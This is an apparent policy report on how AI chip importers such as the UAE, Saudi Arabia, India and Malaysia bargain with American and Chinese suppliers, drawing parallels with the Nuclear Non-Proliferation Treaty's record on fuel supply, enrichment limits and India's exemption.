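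Huawei tried again in 2026. Patrick reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026) that in June the company was still only considering Ascend chips for Latin America. By late August it had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. The bid included 1,408 of its newest Ascend 950 chips for training models and 600 chips for running them. The Next Web notes that this would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, but the 2,008 chips together have the computing power of only about 1,000 H100s.

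The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. By 9 September Egypt was planning a $1 billion AI data centre with Nvidia, according to Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026). Huawei was still exploring Egypt and Malaysia as markets in mid-September (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)), but it shelved its plan for worldwide sales that month.

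Since 30 November, Huawei has instead let foreign customers rent clusters of its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. A cloud company can sell computing abroad without exporting chips, so the launch doesn't show that Huawei has chips to spare for export. No one has yet confirmed that Chinese companies export AI chips in quantity.

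The Ascend 950's price would probably not deter buyers. Epoch AI assumes that the better version costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. The B300 does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, which matters most for training. But the two chips move about the same amount of data from memory per dollar, which often determines how fast a trained model generates answers.

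How much Huawei could help depends on the size of the customer. The table compares four purchases with Huawei's expected 2026 output, which equals 880,000 H100s. Each Nvidia chip counts as 3.4 H100s because an Ascend 950 counts as half an H100 and a B300 has 6.75 times the Ascend's peak speed.

| Purchase | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's bid in Egypt (2,008 chips) | 1,000 | 0.1% |
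| Malaysia's state AI project, if half of its $494 million buys Ascend 910Cs at $20,000 each | 9,400 | 1% |
| The 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington approved for the Emirati company G42 in 2025 | 118,000 | 13% |
| The 600,000 Nvidia chips that the Saudi company Humain plans to buy | 2 million | 230% |

Huawei could supply Malaysia's project with about 1% of its output, but it would fall far short of supplying what Humain plans. Importers that want more chips therefore have fewer alternatives. Even a small importer would have to persuade Huawei to divert chips from Chinese customers, who already want more than it can make.

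It is unclear whether exported Ascend chips would have a location check or off-switch. Huawei could presumably add them, and would have to if China joined an agreement that required them. Buyers would in any case rely on Huawei for software updates and repairs. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, compared the legal conditions of the American and Chinese offers in Egypt. With American suppliers, Egypt would depend on a licence that Washington can revoke. Chinese suppliers have duties to China's intelligence services, and Egypt would have no legal assistance treaty to rely on.

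The United States also claims authority over Huawei's chips. In 2025 it warned that using the Ascend 910C anywhere in the world could violate American export rules (Stan, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, 2026). A state that bought a few thousand Ascend chips might therefore risk its much larger supply of Nvidia chips.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the largest plans of any state considered here. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies.

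In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, provided both met security and reporting requirements. A later Saudi project plans about 27,000 GPUs for 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate Stargate UAE would hold about 320,000 GPUs, and G42's full allotment would have filled only about a tenth of it.

The July 2026 rule removed this limit for a short list of buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 obtain advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, get the same access for themselves and their subsidiaries in the UAE. Emirati state-owned companies do not count as government agencies.

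Any other company in the UAE still needs a licence unless it joins the list. It can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. In July this was stricter than the rule for a Malaysian company. The Commerce Department was then enforcing its worldwide licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other states under an American arms embargo.

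The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, describes this as a trade in which G42 can buy as many of the best chips as it wants but has nine months to become American.

This condition could give Washington considerable control without any special hardware. The US government could give an American G42 direct orders, much as it ordered Anthropic in June to restrict its models. G42 might then have to stop serving Emirati customers from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, even if its chips needed no operating licence. American companies would also own many of the other chips in the UAE. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going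 to G42 and the rest to American companies.

The UAE won these terms partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. The rule cites the UAE's investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for military help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) adds that American technology companies stand to earn more from the change.

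The rule also promises favourable review of licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. Whatever the reason for the promise, it would be hard to justify to another importer as a safety measure.

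The UAE has largely given up its Chinese alternative. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has welcomed the UAE's higher US export status and says it will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Mattone notes that critics fear Chinese companies could rent G42's computing power. The US rule on remote access, announced in November, now limits how much they can rent without a licence.

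If the UAE fell out with the United States today, its chips would keep running because they do not need operating licences. It would lose future deliveries and perhaps the cooperation of American companies in the country. If its chips did need operating licences controlled from abroad, a finished Stargate UAE could lose computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, more than Huawei will produce in 2026.

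### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia wants far more chips than it has been allowed to buy. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, received approval for 35,000 chips, less than 6% of the 600,000 it said that same day it planned to buy. Humain is also planning a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI, which would need about 160,000 GPUs at the rate above.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced the 84-megawatt project mentioned earlier. They plan to start it by the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The July rule did not give Saudi Arabia an exemption like the UAE's. Saudi Arabia is in one of the groups for which the Commerce Department was already enforcing the licence requirement, so Humain's later deliveries depend on further approvals.

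Two analysts assessed the Gulf deals for Hancock in November, while Nvidia was briefly without Jensen Huang. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the deals were fairly secure because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but thought it would probably pay more attention to compliance and to how customers use their chips.

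The executive branch issues export licences, so Congress has limited direct power over them. Saudi Arabia benefits from this while it has the president's goodwill, but a later president could decide differently. The UAE is in a similar position, because the Commerce Department can change its list of approved companies.

Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia can offer capital and energy. It has less reason to turn to China than its size might suggest, because no Chinese company could supply anything close to the computing power of 600,000 Nvidia chips. In principle, it could use Huawei for a small reserve to keep essential services running. Washington would probably object, and Saudi Arabia would find that hard to ignore because Humain needs further licences.

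### India

India's government pays for AI compute but lets private companies own most of it. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, Indian cloud companies supply GPUs that researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices. By the end of 2025 the programme had about 38,000 GPUs, and in February 2026 the government announced another 20,000. Even if each of the first 38,000 matched an H100, together they would have made up less than 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

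American companies plan to build on a larger scale in India than the Indian government does. In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion over five years in a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam. India will therefore host much more compute than its companies own, and an American owner could withdraw its services without touching the hardware.

India's access to chips has changed with American policy. Under the short-lived worldwide licensing system of 2025, India was in the middle tier and faced partial restrictions. The November 2026 rule did not list India among the countries with a higher risk of smuggling.

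Under the 2025 export controls, a company in a middle-tier country could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed cutting this to 200 for companies in several less trusted countries, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the chips had approved security functions. These might include location checks, slower connections between chips, or operating licences.

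The proposal lapsed with the system it would have amended. But it suggests that an importer might first encounter a hardware commitment as a condition of buying more chips, without a treaty. A company that accepted the functions could have bought 8.5 times as many chips. Burga advised against selling even chips with these functions to China or Russia, because those countries might defeat them. The scheme would therefore have most affected countries that the United States was willing to sell to but did not trust enough to leave unchecked.

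India cannot soon replace these chips with its own. Its first large commercial fab, which Tata is building in Gujarat with the Taiwanese company Powerchip, will use 28-nanometre and older processes, several generations behind those used for AI chips. Buying from Huawei would be politically difficult, because India has kept the company out of its 5G networks and has a border dispute with China.

India has influence through its market and its engineers. By a common estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, many of them for American companies. India could hardly tell them to stop work without damaging its own economy, but its size makes American governments reluctant to treat it as an ordinary customer.

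So far India has used that influence to join the supplier group. In February 2026 India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods. The same month, during the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The summit's declaration, which more than 80 countries endorsed, called for wider access to AI resources and included a voluntary charter to promote it. An agreement that increased India's supply of chips would fit that position, but one that gave India a permanently lower class of membership would not. India has refused for decades to join the NPT on such terms.

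### Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours

Malaysia has come closest to choosing Chinese chips. In September 2026 it was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. Stan notes that Malaysia had signed nothing and was considering the 910C, the chip Washington had warned against. No government had yet openly defied that warning.

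According to a fuller version of the Bloomberg report, which InternetUA published in Ukrainian, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim does not want Malaysia merely to consume foreign technology. A person familiar with the government's discussions said the government saw the choice as purely commercial. Malaysia has backed away from Huawei before. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a plan for 3,000 servers powered by Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

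Two months after the Bloomberg report, the Commerce Department put Malaysia on its list of higher-risk countries, citing smuggling. There is no evidence that the Huawei plan played a part. The listing still made Malaysia's supply of American chips less certain while the country was considering an alternative. Huawei's chips might be adequate for a project of this size, but the foreign companies that run most of Malaysia's large data centres would find them much harder to accept.

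Malaysia has its own rule to stop American chips from being sent on to other countries. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through the country. Like American location checks, the permit does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysian data centres.

Chatham House notes allegations that Chinese buyers have used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Not all of them went through Southeast Asia, but smuggling on this scale gives Malaysia some leverage, because American investigators need help from its customs officers. Malaysia could make their work much harder without openly leaving an agreement.

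Most of the Nvidia chips billed to customers in Singapore are delivered elsewhere. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but Singapore's trade minister said in February 2025 that chips delivered there brought in less than 1%. Singapore expects companies on its territory to take account of other countries' export controls where these apply, and it has prosecuted people for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up.

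Singapore is also a founding member of Pax Silica, but that did not keep it off the November list. Its value to the suppliers comes largely from its courts, banks and port, which American companies use to sell across Asia. Singapore and Malaysia also have substantial chip industries, so they are more than customers, though neither could quickly stop Nvidia's production. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, and Micron is building a plant in Singapore to package high-bandwidth memory.

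Indonesia and Thailand have fewer ways to influence the terms. Neither has a chip industry that Nvidia urgently needs or investments in the United States on the scale of the UAE's. Both now need American licences for advanced chips, and Burga would have given both the lower limit. Huawei approached Thailand, among other countries, in 2025, but the outcome of those talks was uncertain.

### Renting from two suppliers

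A state that rents its compute can lose it if the provider closes its account, but it could spread that risk by renting some from Huawei's overseas cloud service. If a government rented 20% of its compute from Huawei and the rest from American companies, it would keep 20% during a dispute with Washington and 80% during a dispute with Beijing. That 20% might be enough for hospitals and tax offices. The government would have to prepare its software for both kinds of chip in advance, and Washington might argue that its warning about using Ascend chips also covers renting them.

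Having two suppliers protects an importer only while they remain rivals, so a treaty that bound both the United States and China could remove that protection.

Renting also affects the states that host data centres. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance on AI chip sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that existing rules already restricted those subsidiaries' purchases of advanced chips, and that lawyers regarded the guidance mostly as a clarification. The restrictions gave many Chinese companies reason to rent chips in Southeast Asia instead. The November rule limits those rentals too, so Malaysian data centres could lose some of their largest customers.

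### What land, energy and capital can buy

Importers have the most bargaining power before they receive the chips. AI companies need electricity and building sites, and the Gulf states can offer both, along with much of the money. Once a data centre is running, its foreign owner has a large investment that it cannot easily move.

At that point the host state has physical control. If the UAE quarrelled with an American cloud company, it could in principle seize the building and keep the chips running, at least until they needed repairs. This possibility gives both sides a reason to settle disputes.

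Operating licences would take away much of this leverage, because chips seized by the host would stop working when their current allowance ran out. Gulf states would therefore lose some of the bargaining power that comes from having the chips on their territory, as well as their ability to leave an agreement. This gives them good reason to demand a share of the signing keys before they allow licensed chips in.

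Leverage from investment is harder for a supplier to neutralise. An investor with more than $1 trillion in the United States can direct future projects elsewhere, although selling existing assets quickly would hurt the investor too. Military cooperation can also give a state leverage, as the Emirati rule shows, but the state has to keep providing it because the next administration may give little weight to help in a past war.

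A Chinese offer can improve an importer's terms even if the importer never accepts it. Egypt had the prospect of an Nvidia data centre within two weeks of the first reports of Huawei's bid. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, describes the American proposal as a response to Huawei's. Egypt might have attracted Nvidia anyway, but the State Department's effort to assemble a rival group suggests that competition helped. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would remove this source of leverage as well.

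### Ranking the importers

The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above. Dependence means how much current or planned compute a state could lose and how hard that compute would be to replace. Leverage means how much the state can influence the suppliers' terms. In both columns, 1 is the highest.

| State | Dependence | Leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 1 | Largest campus; capital and military ties won licence-free access |
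| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 3 | Approval for under 6% of planned chips; capital and energy |
| India | 3 | 2 | No easy Chinese alternative; large market and many chip designers |
| Singapore | 4 | 4 | Needs American companies' business; they also need its port, courts and banks |
| Indonesia and Thailand | 5 | 6 | Modest needs; little that suppliers cannot find elsewhere |
| Malaysia | 6 | 5 | Huawei could supply its state project; useful against smuggling |

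The middle rows are the least certain. Singapore and Malaysia would both rank higher on dependence if the measure included every foreign-owned data centre on their territory. Malaysia would probably rank above Singapore, because it has more land and electricity for data centres.

The UAE ranks first in both dependence and influence because the project that makes it dependent is also valuable to American companies. Malaysia's state project could survive on a small number of Huawei chips, but because it needs so few, Washington risks less by refusing to supply it. A simple division between importers and producers would hide most of the differences between the six rows and imply that the most dependent states have the least influence.

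The division also leaves out who owns the compute. A data centre in India can belong to Google, and G42 may become an American company. If the US government can give orders to the owner, the host country might lose the service even if it held the chips' signing keys.

Importers with leverage have mostly won better terms without becoming independent. The UAE can buy more chips than before, but it depends more on American companies and on a list that Washington can change. If an AI agreement worked the same way, its strictest terms could apply to Indonesia and Thailand, while importers with far more compute negotiated exceptions.

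## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record shows about unequal duties

The NPT, in force since 1970, places heavier duties on the states that had no nuclear weapons. Its record is some of the best evidence on whether an AI agreement with unequal duties would last, and whether importers would get what producers promised. Disputes over reactor fuel and enrichment plants matter as much as the treaty itself, because a state that needs foreign reactor fuel is in much the same position as one that needs foreign chips.

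### Membership and forecasts

The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That total still includes North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to renew it for a fixed time or indefinitely. They extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Graham and Shaw (1998), one of whom led the American effort at the 1995 conference, attribute this partly to a shared view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. The extension came with promises, including one to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996. The test ban opened for signature on time but has never entered into force, and the states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to withhold renewal.

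In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states do today. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on proliferation impressive by historical standards, although its outlook on nearly everything else is pessimistic.

### What kept the number low

It is much harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. Many members never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by signing. Others had an ally's weapons to protect them. Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, counted the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia among the regions under American nuclear protection.

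Exporters also made the technology hard to buy. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The most sensitive technologies are enrichment, which makes uranium usable in most reactors or in a bomb, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, writes that since 1978 members have willingly transferred these technologies in only a few cases, mostly to states that already had them.

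Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry in 1991 by agreeing to inspect each other's sites on equal terms, years before either joined the NPT, so it is hard to credit the treaty for that outcome. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus are better evidence that the treaty helped. They gave up the Soviet warheads they had inherited and joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, a recognised status that the treaty offered them.

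The treaty probably helped most by giving each member some assurance about its neighbours, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of alliances and export controls. An AI agreement that copied the treaty's text would not automatically come with the alliances or export controls.

### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and refused to sign the NPT in 1968. By then it had fought a war with China, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. India carried out five more nuclear tests in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, wrote his essay a few months later to defend them.

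Singh mainly argues for consistency. He asks why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it keeps the five recognised nuclear-weapon states safe. If the weapons are too dangerous for India, he argues, the five should give them up too. He calls the different standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

Singh also blamed the 1995 extension for the timing of the tests. Before then, India could regard the division as temporary. Once the treaty had no end date, he argued, it made the five arsenals legitimate forever, and India could no longer just keep a nuclear option in reserve. He added that nuclear powers suffered no penalty for helping others acquire weapons, citing China's help to Pakistan.

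The argument about consistency is strong, but the extension is a doubtful explanation for the tests. India had exploded a device 21 years before the extension, and Singh described the 1998 tests as continuing policies that dated from almost the first years of independence. A critic of the tests argued in Himal Southasian that India was militarily more secure in 1998 than ten years earlier, and that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real motive.

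Singh wanted an end to the division, but he also wrote that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that this status was not for others to grant. A large importer that resented its place in an AI agreement might respond similarly, by building its own chip industry and demanding to be treated as a producer.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985, is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. It left in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other governments had more than three years to react. They spent much of that time negotiating, and the UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. Aarne and Petrie's argument that a gradual exit gives other states a chance to respond depends on whether those states would use that chance.

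North Korea had little to lose by leaving because it was already isolated and had no nuclear power industry that depended on foreign supplies. Most other members trade far more and would alarm their allies by leaving. One withdrawal in 56 years is a good record for a treaty that members can leave with three months' notice. It suggests that ordinary political and economic consequences can keep states in a treaty fairly reliably without special hardware.

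### The disarmament promise

The world's warheads have fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, so the five nuclear-weapon states' promise to negotiate towards disarmament has had some substance. But most of the cuts came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, in which other treaty members had no part. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026. As Chatham House notes, this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. China is building up its forces more quickly, and France has announced an expansion.

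Frustrated NPT members responded with another treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and sets the same duties for every member. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The states that supported the ban have also stayed in the NPT.

In May 2026 the NPT's five-yearly Review Conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

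Even if the members had agreed, the text would have given states without nuclear weapons very little. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they quarrelled about almost everything else. According to the United Nations, the text lost its references to the urgency of disarmament, to a successor to New START, and to the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons kept language supporting the test ban, which the United States wanted to delete.

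Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that other states would keep their promises if the five did not keep their own. According to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026), the same divisions remained six months later. The next conference is in 2031.

Nakamitsu's warning has not come true so far, though it still could. Members without nuclear weapons have waited more than half a century for disarmament, and almost all have stayed. They have other reasons to stay, chiefly that they do not want their neighbours to have the bomb. This suggests that an AI agreement could also last, but importers could not count on their membership to make producers keep a vague promise.

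### Fuel for Tarapur

The closest nuclear parallel to a chip cut-off began at Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai with two American-built reactors. President Jimmy Carter told Congress that the United States had agreed to supply all the reactors' fuel and India had agreed to use no other (*Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, The American Presidency Project). The agreement dated from 1963 and was to last 30 years, according to a 1981 government statement to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament.

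In 1978, four years after India's first nuclear test, the US Congress passed a law that banned nuclear exports to countries that did not open every nuclear site to inspection, with a grace period for existing applications. India allowed inspections at Tarapur but not at several other facilities. The plutonium for its 1974 test had come from a research reactor, not Tarapur. India argued that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963.

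In May 1980 the American nuclear regulator voted 5–0 against two more shipments of nuclear fuel to India. President Carter overruled it and authorised the export of nearly 40 tonnes. *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) explains that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken their agreement. India might then consider itself free to reprocess the American fuel it already had, and American controls on that fuel would be at risk.

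Congress nearly stopped him. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 97 to block the fuel, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). The Senate's attempt to block it failed 46 to 48, according to the same group's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980). India received only one of the two shipments. In the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said American officials had told India that their own law prevented them from supplying any more, and had proposed in July 1982 that France take over on the same terms.

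The French accepted, then asked for inspections to continue after the original agreement ended in 1993. Rao said India would not agree. Jaswant Singh, 16 years before his essay, was one of the members questioning Rao. He asked why India should now rely on the French when they had not delivered fuel for another Indian reactor. France did become the supplier, and others followed. The dates below come mostly from the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*.

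| Supplier | Years | Why supply ended or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1969–1980 | The 1978 law required inspections at all Indian nuclear sites |
| France | 1982 agreement; ended 1994 | France began to demand the same inspections |
| China | From January 1995 | China was not yet in the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Russia | 2001 | Russia used an exception for reactor safety |
| Russia | 2006 agreement | India asked again under the safety exception |
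| Russia | 2009 contract | The suppliers had exempted India from their main rule |

The 2001 shipment shows how broadly a state can interpret an exception. The group's rules allow shipments that are essential for safety, and Russia said the fuel was for the reactors' safe operation. The United States called the shipment a violation and reported that the "overwhelming majority" of the group had strong concerns, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. Russia sent the fuel anyway. In 2004 it said it would not continue, but by March 2006 it had agreed to another limited supply (RFE/RL, 2006).

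The cut-off hurt India. A member of parliament said in the 1982 debate that Tarapur was running at 40 to 50% of capacity, and the government could not say when French fuel would arrive. But India never accepted inspections at every site. It could hold out partly because its other power reactors used natural uranium, which it could supply itself, as Prime Minister Indira Gandhi explained in the Rajya Sabha's *Nuclear Fuel for Atomic Power Stations* (1982). In terms of the recovery formula, other states could stop only a small share of India's nuclear programme, and India kept finding new suppliers for that share.

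Carter's worry also applies to chips. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses influence over that customer, and may release it from promises made in exchange for the supply. If Washington stopped selling chips to a state that had agreed to location checks, that state would have little reason to keep allowing the checks.

### The attempt to confine enrichment

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a new division between states, within the peaceful nuclear industry. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5% of that isotope, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so a state with an enrichment plant is much closer to a weapon than one that buys its fuel. In an AI agreement, chips correspond roughly to fuel and a fab to an enrichment plant.

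In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) argued that North Korea and Iran had exploited a loophole in the NPT by working towards a bomb under cover of civilian programmes. He was also responding to the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bush wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants. Under his proposal, states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing would get a reliable supply of fuel at a reasonable price.

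The day after the speech, RFE/RL (2004) predicted that the plan would be controversial because opponents could point to the NPT's promise of the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. American officials defended the plan before the treaty's members that spring, arguing that several members had sought enrichment or reprocessing to develop weapons (USINFO, 2004).

Much of the resistance came from the suppliers themselves. Hibbs reports that virtually every other member of the group objected, and that in 2008 the United States gave up the ban and joined the rest in negotiating a list of conditions. Some governments wanted to be able to build their own fuel industry later. Turkey, which was planning nuclear power stations, objected to letting exporters judge whether a buyer's region was stable or its reasons for wanting enrichment were credible. South Africa objected to requiring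 the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, because the protocol is voluntary. Brazil and Argentina had not signed such a protocol and wanted their mutual inspections to count instead.

In 2011 the group agreed on conditions that any state could in principle meet:

- membership of the NPT and full compliance with it
- comprehensive safeguards, with no unresolved problems reported by the IAEA
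- export controls that meet UN requirements
- accepted standards of nuclear safety
- an agreement with the supplier that keeps safeguards in place permanently and controls any resale

The rules also call for suppliers to authorise transfers only to states with an additional protocol in force, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011). Hibbs explains that the text lets a state use a regional inspection system until then, which suited Brazil and Argentina.

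The new rules could be read as a relaxation, because many had treated the old instruction for suppliers to "exercise restraint" as a ban. De Klerk said in an interview with the Arms Control Association that the group wanted to define restraint more precisely, so that it would have rules for cases of legitimate need.

Turkey had the offending criteria deleted, but the final text lets each supplier consider "any relevant factors" at its own discretion, and Hibbs concludes that the deletion changed nothing of substance. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would sell the technology to Brazil or Argentina for the foreseeable future. Bush failed to get a formal division between two kinds of state, but the states that already had enrichment plants could still refuse to sell the technology to everyone else.

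An AI agreement could likewise drop all mention of producers and importers and publish equal conditions for buying chipmaking machines, yet still let the existing producers refuse any sale.

### The Emirates' pledge

In a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that took effect in December 2009, the United Arab Emirates voluntarily made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Other states had refused to accept these limits. A South Korean-led group then built four large reactors at Barakah, and the last began commercial operation in 2024.

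The UAE gave up little that it could use, because it had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel from several competing suppliers. The agreement also lets the UAE ask to renegotiate its terms if the United States offers better ones to another Middle Eastern state.

American officials hoped that other states would make the same promise, but they could not insist on it everywhere. By 2012 they worried that buyers would buy from foreign reactor builders instead. CNAS (2012) quotes one official: "To the extent we lose market share, we lose nonproliferation controls." American chip companies now make much the same argument about Huawei.

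An importer could offer a similar promise not to build its own AI chip fabs in return for a reliable supply of chips. A state with money but no chip industry would probably give up as little as the UAE did with its nuclear pledge, at least for now. But it would take a larger risk, because the AI chip market is much more concentrated than the reactor fuel market. The clause about better terms would be worth copying, since it requires nothing of the producer unless the producer treats another importer more generously.

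### India's exemption

India was treated in the opposite way to states that had joined the NPT and kept to it. In 2005 it began negotiating a nuclear agreement with the Bush administration. In 2006 Congress allowed the president to waive several requirements of American law for the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against supplying states that lacked comprehensive safeguards. The United States asked for the exemption, with support from France and Russia, whose companies also hoped to sell to India.

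India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. It kept its nuclear weapons and military reactors and stayed outside the NPT. In return it got access to foreign reactors and fuel. A month later the United States gave it advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel in a safeguarded plant. In February 2009 the Russian fuel company TVEL signed a $700 million contract covering Tarapur and other stations, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian industry celebrates at home and away*.

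The exemption left the group's rules on enrichment and reprocessing in place, and the 2011 version of those rules excludes any state outside the NPT. The Hindu (2011) reported that the "cartel" had effectively taken back part of India's exemption. Hibbs replies that the suppliers had told India in 2008 that they intended to tighten these rules, and that American, Russian and French officials had never planned to sell India the technology. India is still not a member of the group.

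India had stayed out of the NPT for forty years and tested nuclear weapons when it obtained most of the civilian nuclear trade that other states had given up weapons to get. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991 and received nothing comparable for doing so. The difference was mostly due to India's size, its market and its usefulness to Washington as a counterweight to China. The UAE's licence-free access to chips in 2026 had similar causes.

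India's case offers little hope to small importers because India could wait for better terms. The exemption came 34 years after its 1974 nuclear test. A state whose hospitals relied on AI chips could not go without them for that long.

### Where the analogy fails

A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still have all the electricity it wants, and, as Bush pointed out, it does not need its own enrichment plant as long as fuel arrives. AI chips are general-purpose, so the same chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, depending on its software. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%, but they cannot tell from an idle chip what its owner intends to do with it. Limits on chips would therefore affect far more of an importer's economy than the NPT does, and importers would probably resist them more strongly.

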